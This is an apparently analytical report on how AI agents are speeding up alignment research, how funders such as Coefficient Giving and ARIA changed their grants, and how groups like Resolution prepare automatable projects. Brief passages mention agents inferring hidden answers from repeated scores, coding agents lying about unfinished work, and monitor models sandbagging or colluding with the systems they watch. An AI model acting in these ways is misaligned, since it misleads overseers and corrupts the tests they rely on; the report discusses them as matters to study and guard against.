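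According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of Claude's contribution, so Anthropic was relying on Claude to judge its own work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', which may soon provide a better check.

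Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much Claude speeds up research. If the 26 per cent of work attributed to Claude had previously taken 26 per cent of staff time and now took none, output per person would rise by a factor of 1.35. The work on which Claude collaborates could add a lot more or very little, depending on how much time staff spend closely directing it.

#### From lines of code to research output

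Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what it implies for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model,

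uplift = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1.8 times for a researcher who spends half her time coding and codes eight times as fast. Kwa's figure is higher because he assumes the extra code is worth having, for instance because it lets her run experiments she would otherwise have skipped. If much of that code goes to low-value "Cadillac tasks", his figure is too high. It would also fall to about 2 if AI needs 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same job, which is roughly what METR's first trial suggests. Taking all this into account, Kwa settles on about 2.5.

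Kwa then converts this into a speed-up for AI development as a whole, which also depends on computing power. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if computing power stays the same, the pace of progress grows with the 0.55th power of the speed-up in labour. An uplift of 2.8 makes development only about 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was still well short of a doubling. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

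METR's November estimate of roughly a doubling is more credible because outsiders made it with access to Anthropic, but readers can't properly check it because of the company's redactions.

### Measurements on alignment research itself

These company figures all cover AI research in general, and there are reasons to think the speedup for alignment research could be either larger or smaller. Lermen argues that properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and score. A researcher studying them spends more of her time on design and interpretation, where agents help least. If agents speed up 40 per cent of her project fivefold, rather than 60 per cent, her overall speedup falls from about 1.9 times to about 1.5 times.

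On the other hand, Anthropic pointed out when it published its index that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. A shortage of chips should therefore limit the benefit of extra labour less often. If labour had an exponent of 0.8 in Greenblatt's rule instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 would make the research 2.3 times as fast. The right exponent for alignment research isn't known, and it must vary a lot between tasks such as retraining large models and reading transcripts.

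Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, in Anthropic's data for a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research and development. By these figures, AI-driven work made up about twice as large a share of computing in safety as in the company's research overall. This suggests that safety teams aren't slow to adopt agents, though the figures cover only one week and don't measure results.

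The most direct evidence on alignment tasks is Anthropic's August study, in which agents outperformed the ideas of 28 safety researchers at reducing known failures. The study isn't independent, because it was done in the company's own fellowship programme. It also doesn't measure how much the agents speed up researchers, because no researcher did one project with them and another without them. Anthropic says it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research speeds up progress towards aligned AI.

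The persona project in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest to an independent test. Its agent studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect, a result its reviewer considered potentially interesting. But one minor finding in a rejected paper isn't enough to estimate how much agents speed up alignment research.

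### What a convincing study would measure

A convincing study would follow whole alignment projects, from a broad question to a finding that other people can use. It should include both questions with a clear score and fuzzier tasks, and report the two separately, because an average would hide the difference that matters most for planning. The organisers would fix the questions before randomly assigning access to research agents, so that nobody could hold back the projects on which agents help most. The comparison group would probably have to keep simpler tools, such as a chatbot, since few researchers would now agree to work without any AI, so the study would measure what agents add to those tools.

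The study would need more projects than any experiment so far has included. Suppose about two-thirds of projects take between half and twice as long as the typical one. The organisers would then need about 16 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of speed at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 46 to detect a speed-up of 1.5. At two or three months per project, the study would be a large undertaking, and the models would be out of date by the end. The organisers could keep some unpublished questions in reserve and repeat a smaller version of the study with each new generation of agents.

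Anyone measuring the speedup would have to count all the human hours, including those spent checking the agents' work and following up false leads, and should also record inference spending. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at list prices. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human participants, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so $600 of inference raises the cost of a researcher by half. A researcher who worked 1.5 times as fast would then finish more in a year, but a grantmaker paying list prices would get no more research per dollar.

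Graders who don't know which projects used agents would judge the findings, and other researchers would try to reproduce them. A year later, the organisers could check how many findings had held up and whether any AI company had changed its training or safeguards because of them, though this would only roughly measure how much the research had reduced risk. To see whether safety research was keeping up with capabilities research, the organisers would also need to run the same kind of trial on capabilities projects, and they would need an AI company's cooperation to make those projects realistic.

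## How grantmakers changed the size, speed and purpose of their grants

Foundations and public funders gave safety researchers far more money in 2026 than in 2024, and some of them decided much faster. They mostly cite short AI timelines and the prospect of new donors. Only a few have linked a change to what AI will soon do for research. The most detailed plan for paying to run AI systems instead of paying salaries comes from an interview with a former grantmaker. No foundation is known to have adopted it in full.

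### The Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, the company and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million each, and promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

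OpenAI mainly wanted help supervising AI work that people can't reliably judge. The company asked for research on weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability, including whether researchers could build a lie detector from a model's internal activity. It also welcomed work on honesty and better tests.

The Superalignment team needed all of this before it could trust an automated researcher. But OpenAI justified the grants by saying that superintelligence might arrive within ten years, and did not mention automated research to applicants. The programme is a borderline case under the test of stated reasons, because its connection to expected automation comes from the team's purpose.

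Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research expenses. In 2023 the computing money could pay for experiments on models, but no AI agent could have done the student's own work. In later grants, a "compute" budget may pay for either training and testing the models under study or AI labour, and only AI labour is a substitute for hiring people.

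### Cotra's proposal to pay for AI labour

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed that foundations prepare to buy AI labour on a large scale. She was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in this section, and had led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. She was describing what the foundation might do, not its policy, and has since moved to METR.

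In the full transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra says more than 80 per cent of the foundation's grant money went on salaries. She says that in a few years AI might be better than most of the people the foundation funded. If so, most of the money should go on API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models, or on renting chips. The foundation could still fund much the same mix of activities.

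Ajeya Cotra doesn't give a single date for the switch to AI labour. She thinks a foundation should be ready to spend heavily on it for each kind of work once AI starts to do that work well. She expects many kinds of work to become easier to automate at around the same time, during what she calls "crunch time", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), 80,000 Hours reports that she expected AI to be better than the best experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thought there might be only 12 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control. These forecasts may be out of date, since she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI again and that some of her January predictions were already coming true.

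A foundation may still be needed even though the AI companies also plan to use AI for safety. If their plan fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason will be that they didn't divert much AI labour to it while competitors were close behind. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety.

Cotra's first recommendation is to keep measuring how useful AI is to each grantee, from technical groups such as Redwood Research to policy organisations, and to push grantees and the foundation's own staff to automate what they can. The results might change what the foundation funds. If AI proves very good at mathematics, for example, she would consider moving technical grants towards mathematical approaches, where the same money would buy more progress.

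She also suggests tracking inference spending separately. The foundation already paid for chatbot subscriptions and API credits for many grantees, but separate accounts would show early on whether inference's share of the budget was growing fast enough. Suppose inference takes 2 per cent of a foundation's budget and should take 50 per cent by crunch time, six years away. The share has to grow by about 70 per cent a year, to 3.4 per cent after one year and 5.8 per cent after two. If crunch time is only three years away, the share has to almost triple every year.

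The third problem is approval. A fairly junior employee usually found a grant and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, through as many as four layers. Nobody would want a junior employee to decide on a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour, and Cotra didn't know what process would suit such a decision. She agreed with her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that donors might hesitate for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. She thinks the risk of delay is greatest if AI becomes excellent at mathematics and safety experiments but remains poor at grantmaking, because the foundation's staff would not see the change in their own work.

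#### Could a foundation buy the best models?

These plans will fail if no AI company will sell outsiders access to its best systems when they need it. A company that is far ahead may keep its best system private and release a weaker one that is just good enough to beat its competitors. Or it may sell access at a price few foundations can afford, because it could use the same chips to train its next model.

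Cotra is betting that outsiders will still be able to buy access at the start of crunch time. When she spoke, the leading companies seemed to be within about a month of each other, and companies that close have to sell to satisfy their investors. She is much less sure that outsiders will be able to buy access later, because accelerating growth widens the gap between companies, and the leader has less reason to sell its best system as its lead grows. Suppose two companies are on the same path, one a year behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. If growth speeds up from 50 per cent in the first year to 100 and then 200 per cent, the leader is 1.5 times as capable after one year, twice as capable after two, and three times as capable after three.

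A foundation can protect itself against rising computing prices by owning shares in chip makers and other AI companies. If it holds $100 million in cash and the price of computing triples, it can buy only a third as much computing as before. If it had put half the money into shares that also tripled, it would have $200 million and could buy two-thirds as much.

Shares don't help a foundation if a company refuses to sell it access to its models. Cotra's more extreme suggestion is to own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back for safety work at crunch time, though the foundation would still need an agreement to run a company's latest model on them. A company could also restrict access because of safety concerns. When OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models in September, the restriction applied to its own work, but a similar one on customers would have stalled any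 outside project that relied on those models. Public bodies may be in a stronger position than foundations. UK AISI tells job applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it has priority access to top models, so a foundation that was refused access might do better to support work there.

### What Coefficient Giving changed

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One of them, $160 million for the new alignment organisation Resolution, is almost as large as the 2024 total.

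It also simplified approval. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, and investigations are shorter. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, 12 days after the first conversation. The simpler process removes some of the layers that worried Cotra, but it may not apply to a very large purchase of AI labour, which would not be a typical grant.

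The foundation gives two main reasons for this growth. First, it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, based on coding agents, AI companies' revenue, its staff's own use of AI and rapid progress in capabilities. Second, it expects money from new donors and wants organisations to be large and well run by the time that money arrives. The foundation is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, where automated alignment research is irrelevant. This supports its claim that new money is a large part of the explanation.

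Larger computing budgets look more like a response to automation. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to consider spending more on computation. But it describes this as a way to enable important technical research, and doesn't say whether the money should pay for experiments or agents. It also encourages these grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, which it would have less reason to do if it expected AI to replace most of them soon.

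Funders had also paid for computation before. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered to cover API and cloud costs, with quicker decisions for some of these grants, as part of a plan to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical research. The foundation treated AI that could carry out AI research as a danger. Such AI might soon lead to systems far beyond human level, so the foundation wanted safety methods that would still work for them. It set a high bar for conceptual research and for new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A funder who wanted people to concentrate on what agents do badly might have favored those two kinds of work instead.

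Coefficient Giving says the purpose of Tsimerman's institute is to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it doesn't mention AI doing the mathematics. The institute's close fit with Cotra's suggestion about mathematics therefore counts as coincidental.

Coefficient Giving now has a separate team, led by Claire Zabel, that plans specifically for short timelines. It researches and sets up projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon (*Claire Zabel*). The foundation's other AI teams are organized by subject and plan for both earlier and later dates.

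Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September to find people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, especially among staff at the leading AI companies. *Project Tailwind* explains that the foundation also pays a bounty for successful referrals, uses talent scouts and runs pitch days with partners. The foundation says that top talent is the bottleneck to progress. It could believe this and still expect a great deal of AI labour, since somebody has to found the organisations that would use it, but it doesn't make that argument.

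### Funders with other priorities

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI, started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 awards in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. In one of the chosen projects, economists from Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives can keep an AI system in check, and what changes if its designers can make it forget. In another, Stanford researchers are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. A third, at the non-profit LawZero, pairs an AI component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The institute funds many disciplines because it thinks progress in alignment requires them, and it gives no forecast of what agents will be able to do.

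OpenAI has its own alignment teams but contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, to outside work. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that leading companies are best placed to do research that needs large amounts of computation and access to their newest models, while outsiders can do conceptual and theoretical work that doesn't depend on the companies' assumptions. It says this outside work would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. OpenAI presents the grant as its own and doesn't mention the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so the grant is weak evidence of the foundation's priorities.

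This reasoning resembles the case for doing work that agents do badly, because people are hardest to replace in conceptual work. But OpenAI's argument is based on what companies do badly or would rather not do, and it would hold even if agents never improved.

UK AISI had planned a second round for the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

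The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, comes closer to Cotra's proposal. In its call *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closed on 31 October 2026, it gave priority to "AI-first" projects, which rely mainly on AI to make progress rather than adding it to an existing programme. It asked applicants to spend money on computation to automate their work rather than on large teams, and to show that they could reach concrete milestones within one to three years. Foresight says it wants science and safety to keep up with AI and make use of it, so the preference is a stated response to better AI. However, most of the call is for work outside alignment research: community-owned computers, better coordination between people and AI systems, and AI-driven research in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology.

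Foresight's grants are also small compared with those of the other funders.

| Funder and call | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision | Help with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Fast Grants, 2023 | $100,000 to $2 million | Four weeks after the deadline | Half of each student fellowship, shared with other research costs |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety call, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | About two months after a full proposal | API and cloud costs |
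| UK AISI, Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | About seven months from the fund's launch | Cloud computing and API credits |
| Foresight Institute, 2026 call | $30,000 to $100,000 | About three months after the deadline | Private computing at its two hubs |

Some AI companies give computation directly to researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people who study the safety of models that anyone can download. The credits mainly fund experiments, and the company also gains users for Tinker.

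#### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the clearest change because of what it expected AI to do. It funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. People, and later AI systems, write a formal model of some part of the world, such as a power network, and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI then produces a controller and a proof certificate, which a computer can check efficiently, to show that the controller meets the specification within that model.

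ARIA had planned to award £18 million to a dedicated team that would develop the AI capabilities for this process. Just before applications were due to close, the programme's leaders decided that they would probably choose no one and cancelled the competition. ARIA (2025) explained in November that a specialised team now seemed much less valuable because many of the capabilities would "come online soon by default". The agency based this on a trend in METR's measurements of the last four or five leading models.

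ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now funds work that general AI companies are less likely to do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes expanded work on the mathematical tools and a new focus on cybersecurity. As of September 2026, the programme aimed to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, and it was still accepting proposals for the cybersecurity part, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

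ARIA was responding to expected progress in AI generally, and its decision rests on the same reasoning as the doubts about paying for specialised alignment tools. The programme's formal languages and proof certificates should stay useful for longer than the cancelled work, because better models can use them and people need them to check the results. The decision could still prove wrong if general models turn out to be good at writing code but poor at producing the formal proofs the programme needs. ARIA would then have to restart the competition a year or two late.

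### Spending now or saving for later computation

Wiblin described the saving strategy as keeping billions of dollars ready for crunch time and then spending them very quickly on AI labour, and Cotra accepted the description. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire, expand and make plans.

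Whether a donor should spend now or save depends on the work the money would buy. Anthropic's spring agents cost $22 an hour including computation, and the company paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices $1.5 million buys 10,000 hours of human work or about 68,000 hours of agent work, so an agent is the better purchase if it achieves more than about 15 per cent as much per hour as a human. Agents have already done better than that on problems with a clear score, so a donor doesn't have to wait to fund that work. On the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, and more hours of the same quality might not have helped. Saving makes most sense for open-ended work, provided that agents improve and somebody will sell access to the good ones.

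Even a donor who is sure that AI labour will be cheap later should probably spend some of her money first. Suppose she has $100 million that earns no investment returns, and she spends $10 million now on the people, tests and data that AI agents will need. If that makes later AI labour over about 11 per cent more productive, the remaining $90 million will buy more research than the full $100 million would have. This holds even if the early spending produces no useful research itself. Cotra similarly advises funders to use the time before crunch time for things that are inherently slow, such as physical infrastructure and getting the public used to new policy ideas.

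Late funding can also speed up research only so much, because hard theoretical problems often need several insights, each of which depends on the one before. Cotra says a hundred agents working in parallel may find the first insight sooner, but then they all have to start on the second. So a donor who funds the first step today leaves fewer steps for crunch time.

The case for spending early is stronger if the donations expected from AI wealth arrive. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even 5 per cent would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building. Well-run organisations would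 then be scarcer than money, so helping one to grow now would be worth more than adding to the funds available later.

Berger's projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and Anthropic has since done so, in November 2026. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. The insurance Cotra suggested, holding shares in AI companies, protects a donor when computing becomes expensive, but if the shares lose half their value, the donor has half as much to give. Computing might become cheaper in the same crash, but researchers' salaries and office rents probably wouldn't.

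Organisations that had hired staff expecting new gifts would suffer most. Existing multi-year grants protect them, provided the funder has the cash. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Cotra said its AI team had about 45 people in October 2025. If a team that size handled $1 billion a year, each person would handle about $22 million on average, and many of the staff also do work other than choosing grants. More donors would make the shortage worse unless they brought their own grantmakers.

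Cotra has tried both fast and slow grantmaking. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation could not pay many of the grants it had promised. She made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks and could not look deeply into any of them. Later she spent months working out what good tests of AI agents would look like and published an unusually narrow call for them, which led to $25 million in grants. She acknowledges that with less effort per grant she might have funded twice as much across ten areas, but she thinks deeper knowledge let her help researchers find better versions of their ideas.

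Grantmakers with plenty of money and few staff have a strong case for moving quickly. For example, a grantmaker might be able to investigate either ten proposals thoroughly, six of which lead to good work, or twenty quickly, nine of which do. The quick approach wastes more money but produces 50% more good projects. The case for speed is weaker if bad grants do harm, for example by speeding up capabilities research, or if they tie up talented people for years.

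Other funders save staff time by sharing the work of choosing grants. OpenAI did not set up its own selection process for the £5.6 million it gave to the Alignment Project, and the money paid for proposals that experts had already reviewed. Foresight offers to pass selected applications to another funding platform if applicants agree. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Manifund lets individual regrantors decide independently and can make grants within days.

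Paying for AI labour could ease the shortage, because a foundation that already trusts a research group can double the group's API budget without interviewing anyone new. But someone still has to judge whether the extra agents produced anything useful, which takes longer the more they write. Cotra found AI much less helpful for her own work, including emails about grant decisions, than for her friends' machine-learning research. If that difference lasts, research will speed up sooner than grantmaking, and proposals will spend a growing share of their time waiting for someone at a foundation to read them.

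## How independent research groups choose and prepare projects for AI agents

An independent research group with money for AI labour still needs projects that agents can carry out. A project is ready for automation when it has a clear question, a repeatable test that uses few resources, a score that is hard to game, validation data that the agents never see, and a record of past attempts. Most alignment questions lack some of these at first. Some groups prepare such projects, while others prefer research that agents still do badly.

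### What makes a project automation-ready

Suppose a small group wants to know whether coding agents lie about finishing their work. That question is too vague to give to a research agent. A clearer task is to build test scenarios that distinguish models that lie about unfinished work from models that don't, because the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

For the test, the group trains ten small models, five to claim success when they have failed and five to admit failure. The research agent writes a scenario, such as a request to fix a program that can't be fixed, and runs it on all ten. A judge model then flags reports as false. The score is the share of the lying models' reports it flags minus the share of the honest models' reports it flags. If those shares are 80 and 10 per cent, the score is 0.7.

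Because runs are cheap, the group can repeat each scenario often enough to rule out luck. Suppose the agent writes 100 scenarios that all have a true score of 0.7. With 50 reports from each kind of model, the highest measured score will be about 0.88 by chance, but with 5,000 from each, it will be about 0.72.

The lying models may also differ from the honest ones in ways unrelated to lying. If the training made their reports shorter, an agent could score well with a scenario in which the judge mistakes short reports for false ones. The group can catch this by training a few more models in a different way and hiding them from the agent. It should test on them sparingly, since Anthropic's spring agents worked out hidden answers from repeated scores.

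Finally, the group logs every attempt, including the failures. Agents can then avoid repeating one another's mistakes, and people can see how many attempts it took to get the best score.

Anthropic's August project, in which agents tried to fix known alignment failures, had most of these features from the start. Anthropic chose the problem partly because public benchmarks existed for many of the failures, and because the slow human cycle of proposing a method, testing it and checking for side effects limited progress. It also considered the work comparatively safe to automate, because results would be scored on a benchmark rather than judged by a person who might miss a mistake. Independent groups can start from the same software, which the company released with *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

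Carlsmith suggests first automating a great deal of the research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, then using the results to help automate the rest safely.

A group also has to decide when to start. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests scheduling projects according to when agents will be able to do them, and perhaps postponing those that need a lot of engineering. Suppose a project would take 12 months by hand, or one month with agents that the group expects to have in eight months. If the group writes a detailed plan and waits, it finishes three months sooner and has most of the eight months free for other work. But if the agents take 18 months to arrive, waiting delays the result by seven months. The group could limit this risk by setting a date on which it will start even if the agents haven't arrived.

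### Hobbhahn's proposal to start early

In 2025, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that safety researchers should start automating their work with the models they already had. He expected that AI systems as good as top researchers would eventually make nearly all of this early work obsolete. Until then, he thought, the work would give safety research a head start of some months or years, so that people could use each new AI system as soon as it arrived to make the next one safer.

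Hobbhahn wanted researchers to build their pipeline before a new model came out. They could then plug the model in and do better safety work the same day, just as a coding product improves when its makers switch to a better model. After that, they would automate the steps still done by humans one by one.

The group studying dishonest coding agents might begin by writing twenty scenarios and a checklist for good ones. A model would then write variations for people to check. Next, the group would give the model more of its experts' knowledge, through worked examples or further training. Later, agents would build whole software projects around each impossible job and keep improving them, while people decided which kinds of dishonesty to test for. Finally, agents would take over that decision too. Hobbhahn imagined agents maintaining a million complex scenarios around the clock.

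Later evidence supports the early steps more than the last one. Anthropic's evaluation agent did well when people named the behaviour to test, but models failed METR's more open-ended test of evaluation design. Hobbhahn thought that specialised systems for building evaluations might arrive at least one generation before AI could automate AI research in general. He could still be right, but for now groups should plan to have people decide what to test.

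He also proposed first automating the work that later steps depend on. For example, scenarios that coding agents recognise as tests would give misleading results, so the group should automate its checks for test awareness before it produces scenarios on a large scale. Using a new model to monitor another AI system requires more preliminary steps. Before researchers can rely on the model's warnings, they have to check that it isn't deliberately doing badly on tests and that it won't collude with the system it watches. Hobbhahn wanted researchers to have these checks ready before the model was available.

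He was most interested in safety methods that improve predictably as people spend more on computation. He suggested giving a small organisation $2.5 million to automate one such method, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run would cost twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If safety improved steadily with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs; otherwise, the organisation would close or try again on a similar budget. A funder could therefore use a fairly small grant to find out whether a much larger one would be worthwhile.

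### Will the AI companies do this anyway?

Most leading AI companies also say they plan to automate safety work. In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, one reader asked whether starting a new organisation would achieve more than working on the same ideas at a major company. Another reader thought people interested in this work might do better to join a company's safety team first, because they would need its models, computing power and tools.

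A commenter who favoured a separate organisation replied that companies also do interpretability and evaluations, and nobody concludes that outsiders should stop doing either. An outside organisation could help many safety groups automate their own agendas, which companies are less likely to do. It also wouldn't share an office with a team training more capable models. The commenter thought outsiders got access to new models early enough but lacked the software to use them well. With good software, current models might do as well as the next generation would without it.

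Mehta and Thibodeau formed the team behind Coordinal Research, a small start-up, in an incubator programme for AI safety organisations. They wanted to build a platform on which a researcher could describe an experiment in a sentence, and agents would write the code, run it and return a report. In early 2026, the platform's average score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, almost tripled in a month, at a cost of about $30,000 in computation. Newer models soon did as well or better, and many of the platform's features appeared in Claude Code. Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed budget of $1 million, citing too little research experience, and Mehta wound the company down.

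Good software helped an older model, but the advantage didn't last. The experience of one very small company isn't conclusive, since a better-funded team might have made more of its head start, but it suggests that outsiders should be wary of building general research platforms. They have a better chance with questions, tests and theories that AI companies neglect.

### Resolution's bet on theory

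Resolution is probably the largest attempt so far to build an independent organisation around automated alignment research. It was launched in June 2026 by researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist, leads its scientific work, and its founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In its first couple of months it merged with Timaeus and grew to almost 30 people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It was originally called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

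Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant exceeded the $100 million to $150 million that Resolution had initially hoped to raise. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution plans to spend part of the money on AI labour, as Ajeya Cotra had proposed, and to use that labour for its theoretical work, but it hasn't said how much it will spend. It also plans to buy chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but it doesn't plan any large training runs.

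Resolution says it is acting now because AI systems have become able to make real progress in theory and because AI safety has much more money to spend. It is a clear response to expected automation because it explicitly designed its research around automation, though the new money might have paid for a large theory group even without research agents.

Resolution aims to give people good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that it will be safe. A company can test a model, but it needs some reason to think the model will behave the same way on long tasks in the outside world. A better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn could provide one. So could an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if it runs for long enough on enough data. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and Resolution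 doesn't expect to find one. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplified assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

#### Proofs and experiments as separate checks

Resolution thinks theory will let it automate more of its research. Agents can produce ideas much faster than people can judge them. Experiments can rule out ideas that don't work in practice, and trying to prove that an idea works may show that it succeeded in an experiment only because of a special feature of the setting.

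Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are sound, and an experiment passes 90 per cent of the sound ideas and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. People then have 235 ideas to consider, of which 19 per cent are sound. If each idea must also pass a theoretical check that is equally reliable and whose errors are independent of the experiment's, about 79 ideas remain, of which 52 per cent are sound.

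The benefit is much smaller if the checks tend to make the same mistakes. If an unsound idea that has passed the experiment has a 60 per cent chance of also passing the theoretical check, only 26 per cent of the ideas that pass both checks are sound. The checks could easily share mistakes if the same model designed the experiment and wrote the proof. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from other families, which should help if those models have different weaknesses.

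Irving told Reed in an 80,000 Hours interview that theory may be unusually easy to automate. Models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. But an agent that checks proofs perfectly can still waste a month on an unimportant theorem. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and thinks models are much worse at it than the best people. It therefore wants experienced researchers to direct the agents and record their decisions so that models can learn from them. The first tools will be mundane, such as software tests and prompts for coding agents.

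#### Why one large organisation?

Resolution doesn't think any one of its research directions is very likely to succeed, so it wants to pursue several that can make up for one another's gaps. For example, researchers may prove that debate between AI systems has a safe outcome, but the proof is useless if training never reaches that outcome. People who study how networks learn might be able to say whether it will. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months have only six exchanges, while colleagues who talk every week have about 150.

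The other arguments for a large organisation are practical. AI companies may share their most capable models only with groups that have strong security, and a large organisation can pay for that security once and use it for every project. Resolution also wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if its early automated research goes well, and a donor can give that much to one organisation more easily than to twenty.

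Large organisations also tend to lose the focus and independence that make small research teams productive. Resolution tries to avoid this by giving a few research directors wide control over their own topics, hiring and culture. Its founders stayed out of the AI companies because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also describes Resolution's projects as under-resourced.

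#### Its doubts about finishing in time

Resolution isn't confident that automation will work soon enough, even if the AI systems aren't scheming. Wherever the work depends on research taste, some mistakes will be very hard to catch. Irving and another founder, Jacob Pfau, also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which makes a detailed case against relying on the organisation's central method.

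Resolution's schedule is also tight. In June 2026, Irving expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so it could arrive just as Resolution reached its planned size. He told Reed that governments should slow AI development now.

Part of Resolution's plan could succeed even if automation achieves less than expected. Resolution would consider it useful to show that an approach to alignment faces a fundamental obstacle, because this could steer companies away from an unsafe training method or support the case for slowing down. Its founders also think they could publicise such a result more freely from outside a company. However, an obstacle in a simplified model may not exist in a real system, and a company that wants to continue could easily point this out.

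### Groups that made other choices

METR focuses on measurement, which still depends heavily on people. If Resolution's agents improve, its researchers could use tests like METR's to judge when to trust the agents with more of a project.

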